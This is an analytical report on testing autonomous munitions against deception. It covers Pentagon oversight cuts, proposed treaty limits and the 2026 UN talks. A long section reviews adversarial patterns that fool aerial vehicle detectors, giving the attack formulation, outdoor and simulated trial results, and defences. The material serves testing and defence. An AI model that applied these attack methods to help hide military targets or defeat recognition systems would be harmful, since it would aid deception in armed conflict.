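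These are effects on oversight, and much of the evidence comes from staff who lost colleagues in the cut. GAO's published summary names no weapon that failed in the field as a result. It also says the changes streamlined some processes. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without reducing safety.

Even so, the cut fits badly with testing in use, which needs more analysts and better access to data than a single test before fielding does. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository of digital test data, rather than relying on one that a contractor manages. Such a repository could also hold the records from each flight.

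### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is putting far more effort into buying autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that the command is meant to address a buying system that lags behind technology. According to CSIS, its forerunner, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. The saving Hegseth expected from the test office is less than 1% of that request.

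*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets the command's timetable. The planners aim to discuss legal authorities with Congress by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". None of the reported milestones concerns testing. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because a one-page memo leaves out a great deal, but the planners still have to decide who will test the command's weapons against deception.

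The mission also includes making adaptation a routine part of operations, which is close to what supporters of testing in use want. A command that buys drones for all the services could collect records from every unit and send out corrections. But it would be judging weapons it had bought, so an outside tester would need access to the same records.

### Advisers inside defence firms

Wood and Hamilton accept that reviews are too slow, but doubt that cutting rules will solve the problem. Many rules that look unnecessary exist because of earlier accidents, some deadly, and learned models would remain hard to test quickly even without the paperwork. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms. Review would run alongside development, so a lawyer could ask about a missing spoofing trial while engineers could still change the design.

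Testing in use suits software that keeps changing. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, observe that acquiring some military AI is more like buying a service than goods, which complicates a one-time review. Armed forces also have long experience of lawyers working beside the people they advise. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires legal advisers to be available to commanders, and the United States has not objected to it, as McKee and Colclough note in another Lieber Institute article.

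However, a firm has a financial interest that a commander does not. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, examined recommendations by Pentagon fellows who had worked inside companies. Fellows at major arms exporters called for looser rules on the arms trade, and a fellow at Enron let company officials draft some of the recommendations. Those fellows were not reviewing weapons, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people come to adopt their hosts' views.

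Under the proposal, advisers would give their views only when the company asked, and they would add no oversight. This should encourage engineers to speak openly about faults, but the company could also avoid asking about the decoys that worry it most. The proposal is therefore safest as an addition to independent review. Advisers should not sign the final review of a weapon they helped shape, and they should never see the independent test set.

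Finding enough advisers may be harder. Assigning one lawyer and one operational adviser to each of 20 programmes would take 40 people, more than all the civilians left in the test office. Wood and Hamilton say the advisers would speed up reviews without adding overhead. The advisers might save work later by catching faults early, but the Pentagon would have to find and pay them first.

### Objections to early fielding

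Critics object most to exposing civilians near the front to the risk of an experiment. Supporters reply that every weapon carries such a risk, and that early stages can be limited to areas without civilian traffic. That limit works only if the munition navigates correctly, and spoofing can send it elsewhere. A programme would therefore have to show that the munition resists spoofing before the third stage, which means doing some of the testing that early fielding was supposed to postpone.

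Another worry is that weapons will be fielded early without being tested. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a fast track for new weapons, and DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use it to avoid required tests. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this track, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Supporters can fairly answer that the fast track is meant to put prototypes in soldiers' hands while changes are still cheap, but that benefit depends on somebody recording the prototypes' errors.

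Early use also lets the enemy recover munitions that fail to explode and study which decoys worked. Supporters of early fielding would rather discover a weakness with a few hundred munitions than after buying tens of thousands. They have the better argument during a war, when the enemy will soon face the weapon anyway. In peacetime, an army can learn much of this in exercises that the enemy cannot easily watch.

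The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth criticized the test-office cut, but they also endorsed GAO's call for rapid, repeated rounds of testing. They wrote that by 12 August 2026, eight months after GAO made its recommendations, the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of them.

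## The case that testing cannot be enough

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many governments think that for some autonomous weapons, no test could provide enough evidence of performance to justify their use. They would ban those weapons and limit how armed forces use the rest. Defenders of senior review and supporters of early fielding disagree about when to collect this evidence, but both expect it to justify using a weapon.

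### From unknown errors to unlawful attacks

The argument is that nobody can list in advance every object that a learned target recognition model will mistake for a launcher. In peacetime these mistakes might be tolerable, because such objects turn up by chance and testers can estimate how often. In war, the enemy looks for objects that fool the model and puts out more of them, so the error rate measured on a test range may be far below the rate in combat. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons these weapons are "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict.

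The law requires commanders to judge an attack before launch, when they do not yet know what an autonomous weapon will strike. The ICRC concludes that they must therefore judge every strike the weapon could make, across its whole search area and for as long as it is active. A commander who cannot predict what the weapon will attack cannot do this, and the ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". Commanders also need to understand how the weapon reacts to spoofing and other countermeasures.

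This argument does not rule out every learned model. The ICRC asks that users be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects "sufficiently" to be reasonably satisfied that an attack will not be indiscriminate. The ICRC is most doubtful about models that keep learning after launch and about complex swarms, whose drones may behave together in ways nobody planned. The munition that hunts missile launchers is a less clear case, because its model's errors are unknown but stay the same throughout the flight.

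Much therefore depends on what "unpredictable" means. When the ICRC first proposed its ban in 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that he expected the debate to turn to the meaning of such terms. Governments were still arguing about their meaning in September 2026.

The ICRC supports legal reviews under Article 36 and thinks rigorous reviews should already produce many of the limits it wants. But it does not consider reviews sufficient, partly because states disagree about which limits existing law implies.

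### Who would ban what

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to attack people. Its aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC, 2026). The treaty would restrict the others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, in places without civilians. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of each operation, and require human supervision.

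The ban on targeting people rests partly on a problem that better testing would not solve. Attacking a soldier who is surrendering is unlawful, but there is no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Testers measuring how well a model recognises surrender would have trouble agreeing on the correct labels for their pictures. If the model learned to spare anyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers could get past it by raising their hands, even though this may be perfidy.

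Human Rights Watch and its allies in Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want a broader ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people and any that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. A treaty would require such control over all other autonomous weapons. Under this proposal, a munition could recognise launchers perfectly in every trial and still be unlawful if people had too little control over its attacks. Part of the campaigners' objection is ethical, and no test result could resolve it, because they think a machine should not decide whom to kill even if it makes no mistakes.

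JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general has also called for a global ban and described autonomous weapons as "morally repugnant". But in August 2026 the UN and the ICRC jointly asked for the ICRC's two narrower bans.

Other governments would keep the weapons and limit their use. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that negotiated on these weapons at the UN, sets out the limits under discussion. Under this draft, states should make sure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it may make by itself. The draft does not ban weapons that target people.

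The ICRC's proposed limit on types of target would affect how engineers respond to deception. The munition could attack missile launchers, which are military by nature, but retraining it to recognise launchers disguised as lorries would endanger real lorries. The ICRC similarly warns about weapons meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may be using trucks of the same shape. Under the limit, the army would probably have to let a person select disguised launchers as targets.

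### What limits do when the model is wrong

Suppose a navy sends munitions to hunt warships in an area closed to civilian shipping, where the enemy has anchored 20 empty barges fitted with radar reflectors. Suppose also that an army sends similar munitions to hunt launchers in a town with 300 civilian lorries. In tests, each model classified 1% of false targets as real, but the enemy has found a trick that raises the figure to 10%. Both forces have enough munitions to attack everything their models classify as a real target.

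| Place | False targets | Expected wrong strikes at 1% | Expected wrong strikes at 10% | What the wrong strikes hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed sea area | 20 barges | 0.2 | 2 | Empty barges |
| Town | 300 lorries | 3 | 30 | Civilian lorries and people nearby |

The testers were wrong by the same factor in both places. Their mistake wastes about two of the navy's munitions at sea, but it may kill dozens of people in the town. If a plywood launcher stood between houses, a strike on it could kill civilians, and the army would gain nothing. Limits of this kind make it less important for the tests to be right.

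They do not remove the risk. A fishing boat may enter the closed area, or a false satellite signal may lead the munition out of it. Each limit restricts a different kind of damage, and an enemy can weaken each one:

| Limit | What a deceived munition can still do | How the enemy can weaken the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Attack decoys, and civilian objects that the model mistakes for launchers | Disguise launchers as lorries |
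| Only areas without civilians | Waste itself on decoys | Send a false position signal |
| Ten minutes of flight | Attack anything within reach in that time | Spoof the clock, if the timer uses satellite time |
| Five attacks before an operator checks the results | Make up to five wrong strikes | Jam the video that the operator needs |

The time limit is especially useful against spoofing, because a false signal can send a munition to the wrong place but not beyond the range of its fuel. At 120 kilometres per hour, a munition with 30 minutes of fuel can reach any point within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. With ten minutes of fuel, it can reach only 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. A commander can check the smaller area for civilians much more easily.

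Limiting the number of attacks matters most when many munitions use the same model. A decoy that fools one of them will probably fool the others, so 50 munitions could all make the same mistake before anyone noticed.

These limits also have a military drawback. An enemy that knows the munition is not allowed to search towns has a reason to move its launchers into them. The attacker can still strike there with weapons whose targets a person selects, but that may be slower and more dangerous for its troops.

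Armed forces already observe many of these limits. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of these weapons. It worries that loitering munitions and AI targeting are eroding this practice.

Older treaties contain similar rules. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target and will destroy or deactivate itself. In 1996 governments restricted landmines with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long the mines could stay active. Most states found these rules insufficient for mines that a person sets off, and banned those mines in 1997.

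The landmine is a better precedent for limits on what autonomous weapons may target and where they may be used than for a ban on unpredictable weapons. A mine's mechanism is simple, and a tester can establish exactly how much weight sets it off, but the user cannot know who will step on it.

### The UN talks up to November 2026

Governments discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

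The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. But it says only that states "should" carry out tests, including realistic simulations of how forces would use the weapon. The draft does not mention decoys or spoofing, both of which Directive 3000.09 names. The word "countermeasures" appears only in a clause that would let states keep a few unlawful weapons for training and for developing defences against autonomous weapons.

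In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the expert group, Stop Killer Robots asked for changes to make the section on testing and legal review part of a binding treaty.

The July 2026 draft went further on testing. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. An enemy who keeps changing its decoys is arguably part of a variable environment, but a government could also meet that wording by testing in different weather. The ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and no longer included the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

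According to a United Nations transcript, Australia supported adding a qualifier such as "adequately" before words like "predictable" and "explainable" at the group's last session. This is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it would let each government decide what is adequate. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

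The review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this work. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold calls the result non-committal and favours a treaty, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

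The conference therefore created no new international duty to test autonomous weapons against deception. Supporters of a treaty may now look for another route, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) had already described one in August. If at least 65 parties to the CCW agreed, they could hold a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that enough parties might agree, although a state that supports a treaty in principle may not want to negotiate one without Russia and the United States.

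### Replies to the argument

Deception also works on people and older weapons. A pilot may bomb a plywood launcher, and a false satellite signal can send a guided bomb off course. Russia's delegate went further at the preparatory meeting and said that autonomous weapons have advantages that can significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures.

This reply partly answers the argument by showing that an enemy's ability to fool a weapon does not by itself make the weapon unlawful. The ICRC itself uses satellite-guided munitions as an example of weapons that commanders can use lawfully only if they understand how spoofing affects the weapons. But a person has at least chosen the target of a guided bomb. The claim that machines make fewer mistakes than people also changes the question from whether a commander can foresee a weapon's effects to whether the alternative is worse.

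Another objection is that outsiders cannot easily verify the limits. An inspector can count munitions but cannot tell from the casing which targets the software will accept, and an update could change those targets overnight. This is a serious problem for a treaty, but it does not show that testing is enough, because outsiders cannot verify secret test results either. Inspectors can check some limits from the hardware. The recovered V2Us had no modem, which ruled out supervision in flight, and an engineer can work out a munition's range from its fuel tank or battery.

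Rivals may also ignore the limits. The ICRC concedes that military powers are reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do, but argues that bans work best before armies have the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995. It may be too late for that with munitions like the V2U. A government could reasonably refuse to sign a treaty because its rivals might ignore it, but its own weapons would be no more predictable, and it would still have duties to civilians.

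The best reply to the argument is that testing can establish the limits within which a weapon is predictable. Testers do not need to list every error if they can show that a munition works over open ground in clear weather, and commanders then use it only in those conditions. The ICRC largely accepts this, since it calls the draft's testing requirements "essential". The remaining dispute is whether each army should set such limits for its own weapons or a treaty should set some for everyone.

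Limits on how a weapon is used may differ in how much they depend on test results. A rule that allows attacks only in clear weather relies on the model behaving as it did in the tests, and a new decoy could make it fail even in clear weather. Restricting the weapon to short flights over areas without civilians limits the harm even if the model is wrong about everything it sees. Commanders therefore have good reason to prefer limits on flight time and area when testers are unsure what the enemy will try.

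## Do laboratory attacks on image recognition work in the field?

An enemy who wanted to hide a missile launcher from the munition could paint an adversarial pattern on it. Between 2013 and 2020, researchers published thousands of papers on such attacks and defences against them, but much of that work altered image files without printing the patterns. In the few outdoor trials from the air, patterns have sometimes cut a model's confidence by more than half and sometimes had no effect. Testers need to know which result to expect, because each flight they use on a painted launcher leaves one fewer for testing a heated decoy.

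### What an adversarial pattern is

Suppose a model examines an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) that makes the model as wrong as possible:

choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with δ inside set limits

Here f(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered image, and L, the loss, is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. Early work usually limited how much any pixel could change, so that people would not notice the change. For a patch, the attacker can change the pixels by any amount, but only within a small area.

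Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's score when their effects add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and that brightening any pixel by 0.02 moves the "launcher" score by 0.00002, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. Randomly brightening or darkening every pixel by 0.02 typically moves the score by about 0.002, because most of the effects cancel out. An attacker who knows how each pixel affects the score can choose which to brighten and which to darken so that every change lowers it, for a total of 10,000 × 0.00002 = 0.2. A launcher that scored 0.9 now scores 0.7, and a munition with a threshold of 0.8 flies past it. Real models are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in roughly this way.

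In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can use it to calculate changes to an image that are likely to fool it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy and typically trains a substitute model, hoping that a pattern that fools the substitute will also fool the real one. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research institute RAND, compares these attacks on a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time on ordinary pictures. The classifier's accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had the model and to 18% when the attacker had neither the model nor its training data.

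Secrecy therefore gave little protection in that experiment. It may protect a military model better, because the substitute model in the experiment was trained on pictures very similar to the target's. The attacker could also alter every pixel of the image file, but someone camouflaging a launcher in the field can't control every pixel that a weapon's camera records.

### What printing and distance do to a pattern

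The printer, the weather and the camera all change the pattern an attacker designs. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than requested.

Distance weakens the attack more. The pattern was 256 dots wide and covered two metres of a vehicle's roof. When each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the pattern is only about 36 pixels wide, so each pixel blends roughly seven dots across its width and the fine detail disappears. A slanted view squeezes the pattern further, and sunlight changes its colours.

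Attackers can recover part of the effect by optimising over many views at once:

choose δ to maximise the average of L(f(t(x, δ)), y) over many views t

Each transformation t simulates one combination of distance, angle, light and printing error. The resulting pattern is a compromise that works tolerably in many views but isn't ideal for any of them. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this compromise weakens the attack, using 24 simulated overhead images and a model that outlines vehicles. They counted a vehicle as lost if the model's outline no longer overlapped the true one enough.

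| Pattern | Vehicles the model lost |
|---|---|
| A separate pattern for each image, any colours | 100% |
| A separate pattern for each image, printable colours | 100% |
| One pattern for all vehicles and views, any colours | 58% |
| One pattern for all vehicles and views, printable colours | 42% |

An enemy cannot repaint a launcher for each video frame, so only the last row resembles a real threat. Fitting a pattern that hides a vehicle from the recognition system in a single image, as some papers do, is much easier.

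### Early physical attacks

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) trace the early history of physical attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. Kurakin and colleagues made the first by altering pictures digitally, printing them and photographing the prints with a phone. The prints could still fool Inception v3, an image classifier, but less effectively than the altered digital files. Lu and colleagues then found that changes in angle and distance weakened such attacks. Athalye and colleagues responded by optimising over many views, and 3D-printed a turtle that a model labelled as a rifle.

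Thys and colleagues made cardboard patches that hid people from a detector called YOLOv2. The patches worked poorly against its successor, YOLOv3, so a routine software update could make a patch ineffective. Czaja's and den Hollander's groups, who did the first studies on overhead images, tested patches only on a computer. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how work on whole-vehicle camouflage also began in simulators.

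### Two outdoor trials that disagree

Du and colleagues tested their patterns outdoors against a YOLOv3 car detector to which they had full access. They put printed sheets measuring about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars, and in some tests laid printed strips on the ground around a car instead. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

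The sheets on the car's roof and the strips on the ground around it cut the detector's average score for a car by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the type of pattern. On the side street, the sheets cut the score by 66% to 80% and the strips by 25% to 57%. In the digital test on image files, the strips had done better than the sheets, the opposite of the result on the street.

The team had optimised its patterns on photographs of the same street and car park used in the trial, which gave the attacker an important advantage. The outdoor trial also included no car with a random pattern of the same size for comparison. On image files, random patterns alone reduced scores by 22% to 51%, so some of the outdoor drop may have come just from covering the roof.

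The attack was much less successful in RAND's trial. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through the California desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In earlier tests on image files, their patches had reduced detection by three versions of Faster R-CNN, a common detector, to nearly zero. In the desert, the patches interfered with the detectors' ability to locate the Jeep when the drone flew low, but stopped working when it was above roughly 100 feet (30 metres).

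In the technical paper on the same trial, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". That claim is too strong, given the effect at low altitude. They do acknowledge that some of the evaluation was qualitative and that none of the detectors was tuned for the site.

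A likely reason for the different results is that Du and colleagues knew the place, whereas the RAND team computed its patches from other collections of images and then met desert glare, dust and trees. Access to the models does not explain the difference, because both teams had copies of the models they attacked. Height alone does not explain it either, because the patterns in Du's trial worked at 40 and 60 metres. An enemy defending a fixed launch site would be closer to Du's position, since it could photograph its own launchers from drones for as long as it liked, but it would still need the munition's model or a good substitute.

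*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) credits its table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and the figures match, so it should not be counted as a second successful outdoor trial. In its new digital tests, an optimised roof pattern cut YOLOv3's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects correctly, from 56 to 6. A random pattern cut it to 20, so about 70% of the drop required no optimisation.

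### Simulations and scale models in 2026

Shrestha and colleagues ran the most careful of the recent tests. They rendered vehicles in a simulated city and placed either an adversarial decal or an ordinary one of the same size on each roof. They designed the adversarial decal with access to two of the eleven models. The table gives results for eight of the eleven.

| Model | Type | Did the attackers have access? | Vehicles lost with an ordinary decal | Vehicles lost with the adversarial decal |
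|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Outlines vehicles | No | 17.3% | 76.8% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Outlines vehicles | Yes | 0.1% | 12.7% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Outlines vehicles | No | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, told to find "a car" | Outlines what a text prompt describes | No | 32.6% | 43.3% |
| RetinaNet | Draws boxes round vehicles | Yes | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Draws boxes round vehicles | No | 1.1% | 2.9% |
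| FCOS | Draws boxes round vehicles | No | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| YOLOv8n | Draws boxes round vehicles | No | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The adversarial decal hardly affected the models that draw boxes around objects, the kind the V2U reportedly uses. DeepLabv3 appears very vulnerable, but it found only 27% of the vehicles before the attack, so its result is based on a small and perhaps unusual group of vehicles.

SegFormer-B0 lost far fewer vehicles from greater heights and at shallower angles. In views from nearly straight above, it lost 69% of vehicles at 19 to 30 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Over all heights, the loss rate fell from 29% within ten degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The camera on a munition approaching at a shallow angle would barely capture a pattern on a roof.

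The team then tested printed decals on toy cars. Scale models are a reasonable shortcut because a car one-fiftieth the size, photographed from one-fiftieth the distance, fills the same number of pixels. They don't reproduce full-size paint, haze or the movement of an aircraft. RetinaNet detected the car in all 21 of the photographs that matched the simulated heights. With no successes in 21 attempts, the highest success rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

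1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

The comparable rate in simulation was 12.1%, so we cannot tell from the toy-car test whether printing weakened the attack. The attack succeeded in only one photograph, which corresponded to a lower height than any in the simulation.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) also combines a driving simulator with printed models, 1:24 copies of an Audi. Its patterns cover the vehicle, so they do not depend on a view of the roof. The attackers designed the patterns with access to YOLOv3, then tried them on other detectors without that access. The simulated camera circled the car at elevations from 0 to 60 degrees, which is closer to a diving munition's view than a view from directly overhead.

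#### Do newer models resist better?

Many newer vision models are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Older convolutional models start with small neighbouring areas and combine them. Shrestha and colleagues attacked one model of each type with full access, keeping the rest of the design the same. At first the transformer seemed almost immune, as the adversarial decal added only 0.2 percentage points to its losses, compared with 11.5 for the convolutional model.

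However, the attack software had failed to improve its pattern against the transformer. After the team repaired it, the figures were 15.2 and 5.6 points, and the transformer still did better, though on a single run of each. A tester who had stopped at the first result would have mistaken a fault in the attack for a strength of the model.

### Is it worth an enemy's trouble?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply. An enemy needs to know a good deal about the model and cannot choose the camera's angle or distance. A pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work against distant surveillance aircraft. Once the Pentagon notices the pattern, engineers can retrain the model to recognise it. The enemy may do better with a simpler method, such as a net, that requires no knowledge of the model.

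Their experiment with sound supports the last point. Software that identified speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered this to 70%. Adding static, which anyone can do, lowered it to 56%, and slightly reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarial attack was meant to fool software that transcribes speech.

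Radar gave a similar result. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues placed a metal reflector about 30 centimetres wide on each vehicle. The model's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 without any adversarial calculation. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Reflectors also make bright spots that attract attention, so they are a poor way to hide a launcher.

Most later evidence supports RAND's view. The simulated decals became less effective as height increased and barely affected detectors that draw boxes around objects. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world.

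RAND's argument is weaker for the munition than for the surveillance system RAND studied. That system might watch from 250 kilometres away, while a munition detects any pattern in more detail as it approaches its target. If the munition keeps checking its target during the dive, a pattern that was too small to matter during the search could make it break off the attack.

The cost argument is also somewhat weaker now. RAND doubted that an enemy could work an effective pattern into the paint of a moving vehicle. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* restricts its patterns to fixed camouflage colours and reports that they still make several modern detectors worse at detecting people. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to deceive both drone software and human observers. An army that already paints its vehicles would pay little extra for a pattern that might also confuse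 a model.

One of RAND's calculations is too optimistic for the defender. RAND calculates that if a pattern fools the model in 99% of frames, the model would still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This holds only if errors in successive frames are independent. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next.

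RAND also studied only hiding targets and left decoys for later work. In principle, an enemy with a copy of the model could use the same mathematics to raise a cheap dummy's score as a target.

### Defences and what they cost

#### Adversarial training

Engineers can attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers. They choose the model's parameters to minimize the loss under the attack that increases it most. RAND's radar test gives a rough idea of the benefit. Retraining on vehicles with reflectors raised the model's score on such vehicles from 32 to 56, almost the original 57. RAND gives no new score for vehicles without reflectors, so it is unknown whether retraining made the model less accurate on them. The retraining also dealt with only one known trick, and a different arrangement of reflectors might require more retraining.

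#### Changing the input or the model

Zhang and colleagues tested another defence, which scrambles each image in a secret way before the model processes it. This made attacks much less effective but lowered ordinary accuracy by 20%. They also tried splitting the training data among three models, so that engineers could replace one if an enemy stole it. Each model had less training data and was less accurate under a black-box attack, at 10% to 12% instead of 18%.

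Resizing the image may be a cheaper defence. A pattern that works at one scale often fails at another, so RAND suggests running models at several scales and combining their outputs. However, the munition's small computer would have to do several times as much computation.

#### Detecting odd inputs

Some defences try to find and remove suspicious patches before the model processes the image, and many of them search for unusually busy texture. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that printable decals will be harder to find this way, because they contain less fine detail than the digital patches researchers usually use to test such defences, but have not tested this. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 benchmark which found that detectors do not reliably recover even when a defence locates the patch accurately. Testers should therefore count the launchers the detector finds after the defence has run, and also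 check how often the defence erases ordinary markings.

#### Several sensors

A printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera should not fool a radar and may not fool an infrared camera, though neither outdoor trial tested this. RAND therefore prefers combining sensors as a defence, but it did not measure how much protection this gives.

Combining sensors can go wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the system. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each change erased the record of the pedestrian's movement. A munition with similar software could lose track of a launcher if a pattern made the camera-based classification keep changing, even while the radar detected the launcher clearly.

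#### Certified bounds

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the model's answer. One method divides the image into overlapping windows, has the model label each window separately and takes a vote. If there are 100 windows and a patch can touch at most 12, the patch can move at most 12 votes from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 24. No such patch can reverse a win for "launcher" by 70 votes to 30, but one might reverse a win by 60 to 40, so the defence gives no guarantee in that case.

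Unlike the other defences here, this one has a proof that holds whatever the attacker knows. But each window shows only part of the launcher, so the model makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The guarantee covers only patches up to the assumed size, which camouflage over the whole vehicle would exceed. It also applies to wrong labels, such as when the model labels a plywood decoy a launcher by 70 votes to 30.

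Keeping the model out of enemy hands may be the most cost-effective defence. The National Academies call strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Keeping the model secret works less well for munitions, since some will land unexploded in enemy territory with the model on board. Researchers have broken many published defences by designing attacks specifically to defeat them, so a defence that helps in tests may not keep helping.

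### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to improve defences against such attacks. In its budget documents, DARPA called existing defences "brittle" and blamed weak testing and a focus on individual attacks. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), GARD produced new algorithms and open-source tools, and passed some to the Pentagon's AI office before winding down in fiscal 2024.

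GARD's tools may be its most useful result for testers. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed that tests a defence against known attacks and lets researchers vary the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that GARD helped to develop. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said at an online event hosted by CSIS that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but DefenseScoop's report includes no figure for how much protection they provide or how much they reduce accuracy.

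The successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), moves from building defences to attacking whole systems. DARPA's *SABER* page states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield AI remain largely unknown. This is more cautious than RAND's position, because a lack of demonstrations could mean either that the attacks don't work or that few people have tried them properly.

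DARPA's SABER programme is assembling a red team to attack ground and air systems that forces could field within one to three years. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider effects on several sensors, and will receive different amounts of information about each system so that DARPA can measure how much access matters. It can combine methods, for example by stealing a model in a cyberattack and then printing a pattern designed to fool it. DARPA quotes the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that nobody has fully explored such combinations. These descriptions of SABER do not include success rates.

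### What to change in a test of the munition

The munition's tests should include adversarial patterns but focus more on nets, heated decoys and spoofing, which don't require a copy of the model. Testers can do most of the work on adversarial patterns on a computer. If a red team with full access to the model cannot fool it with image files, a printed pattern is unlikely to fool it, provided the team has first shown that its attack software works on a model with known weaknesses.

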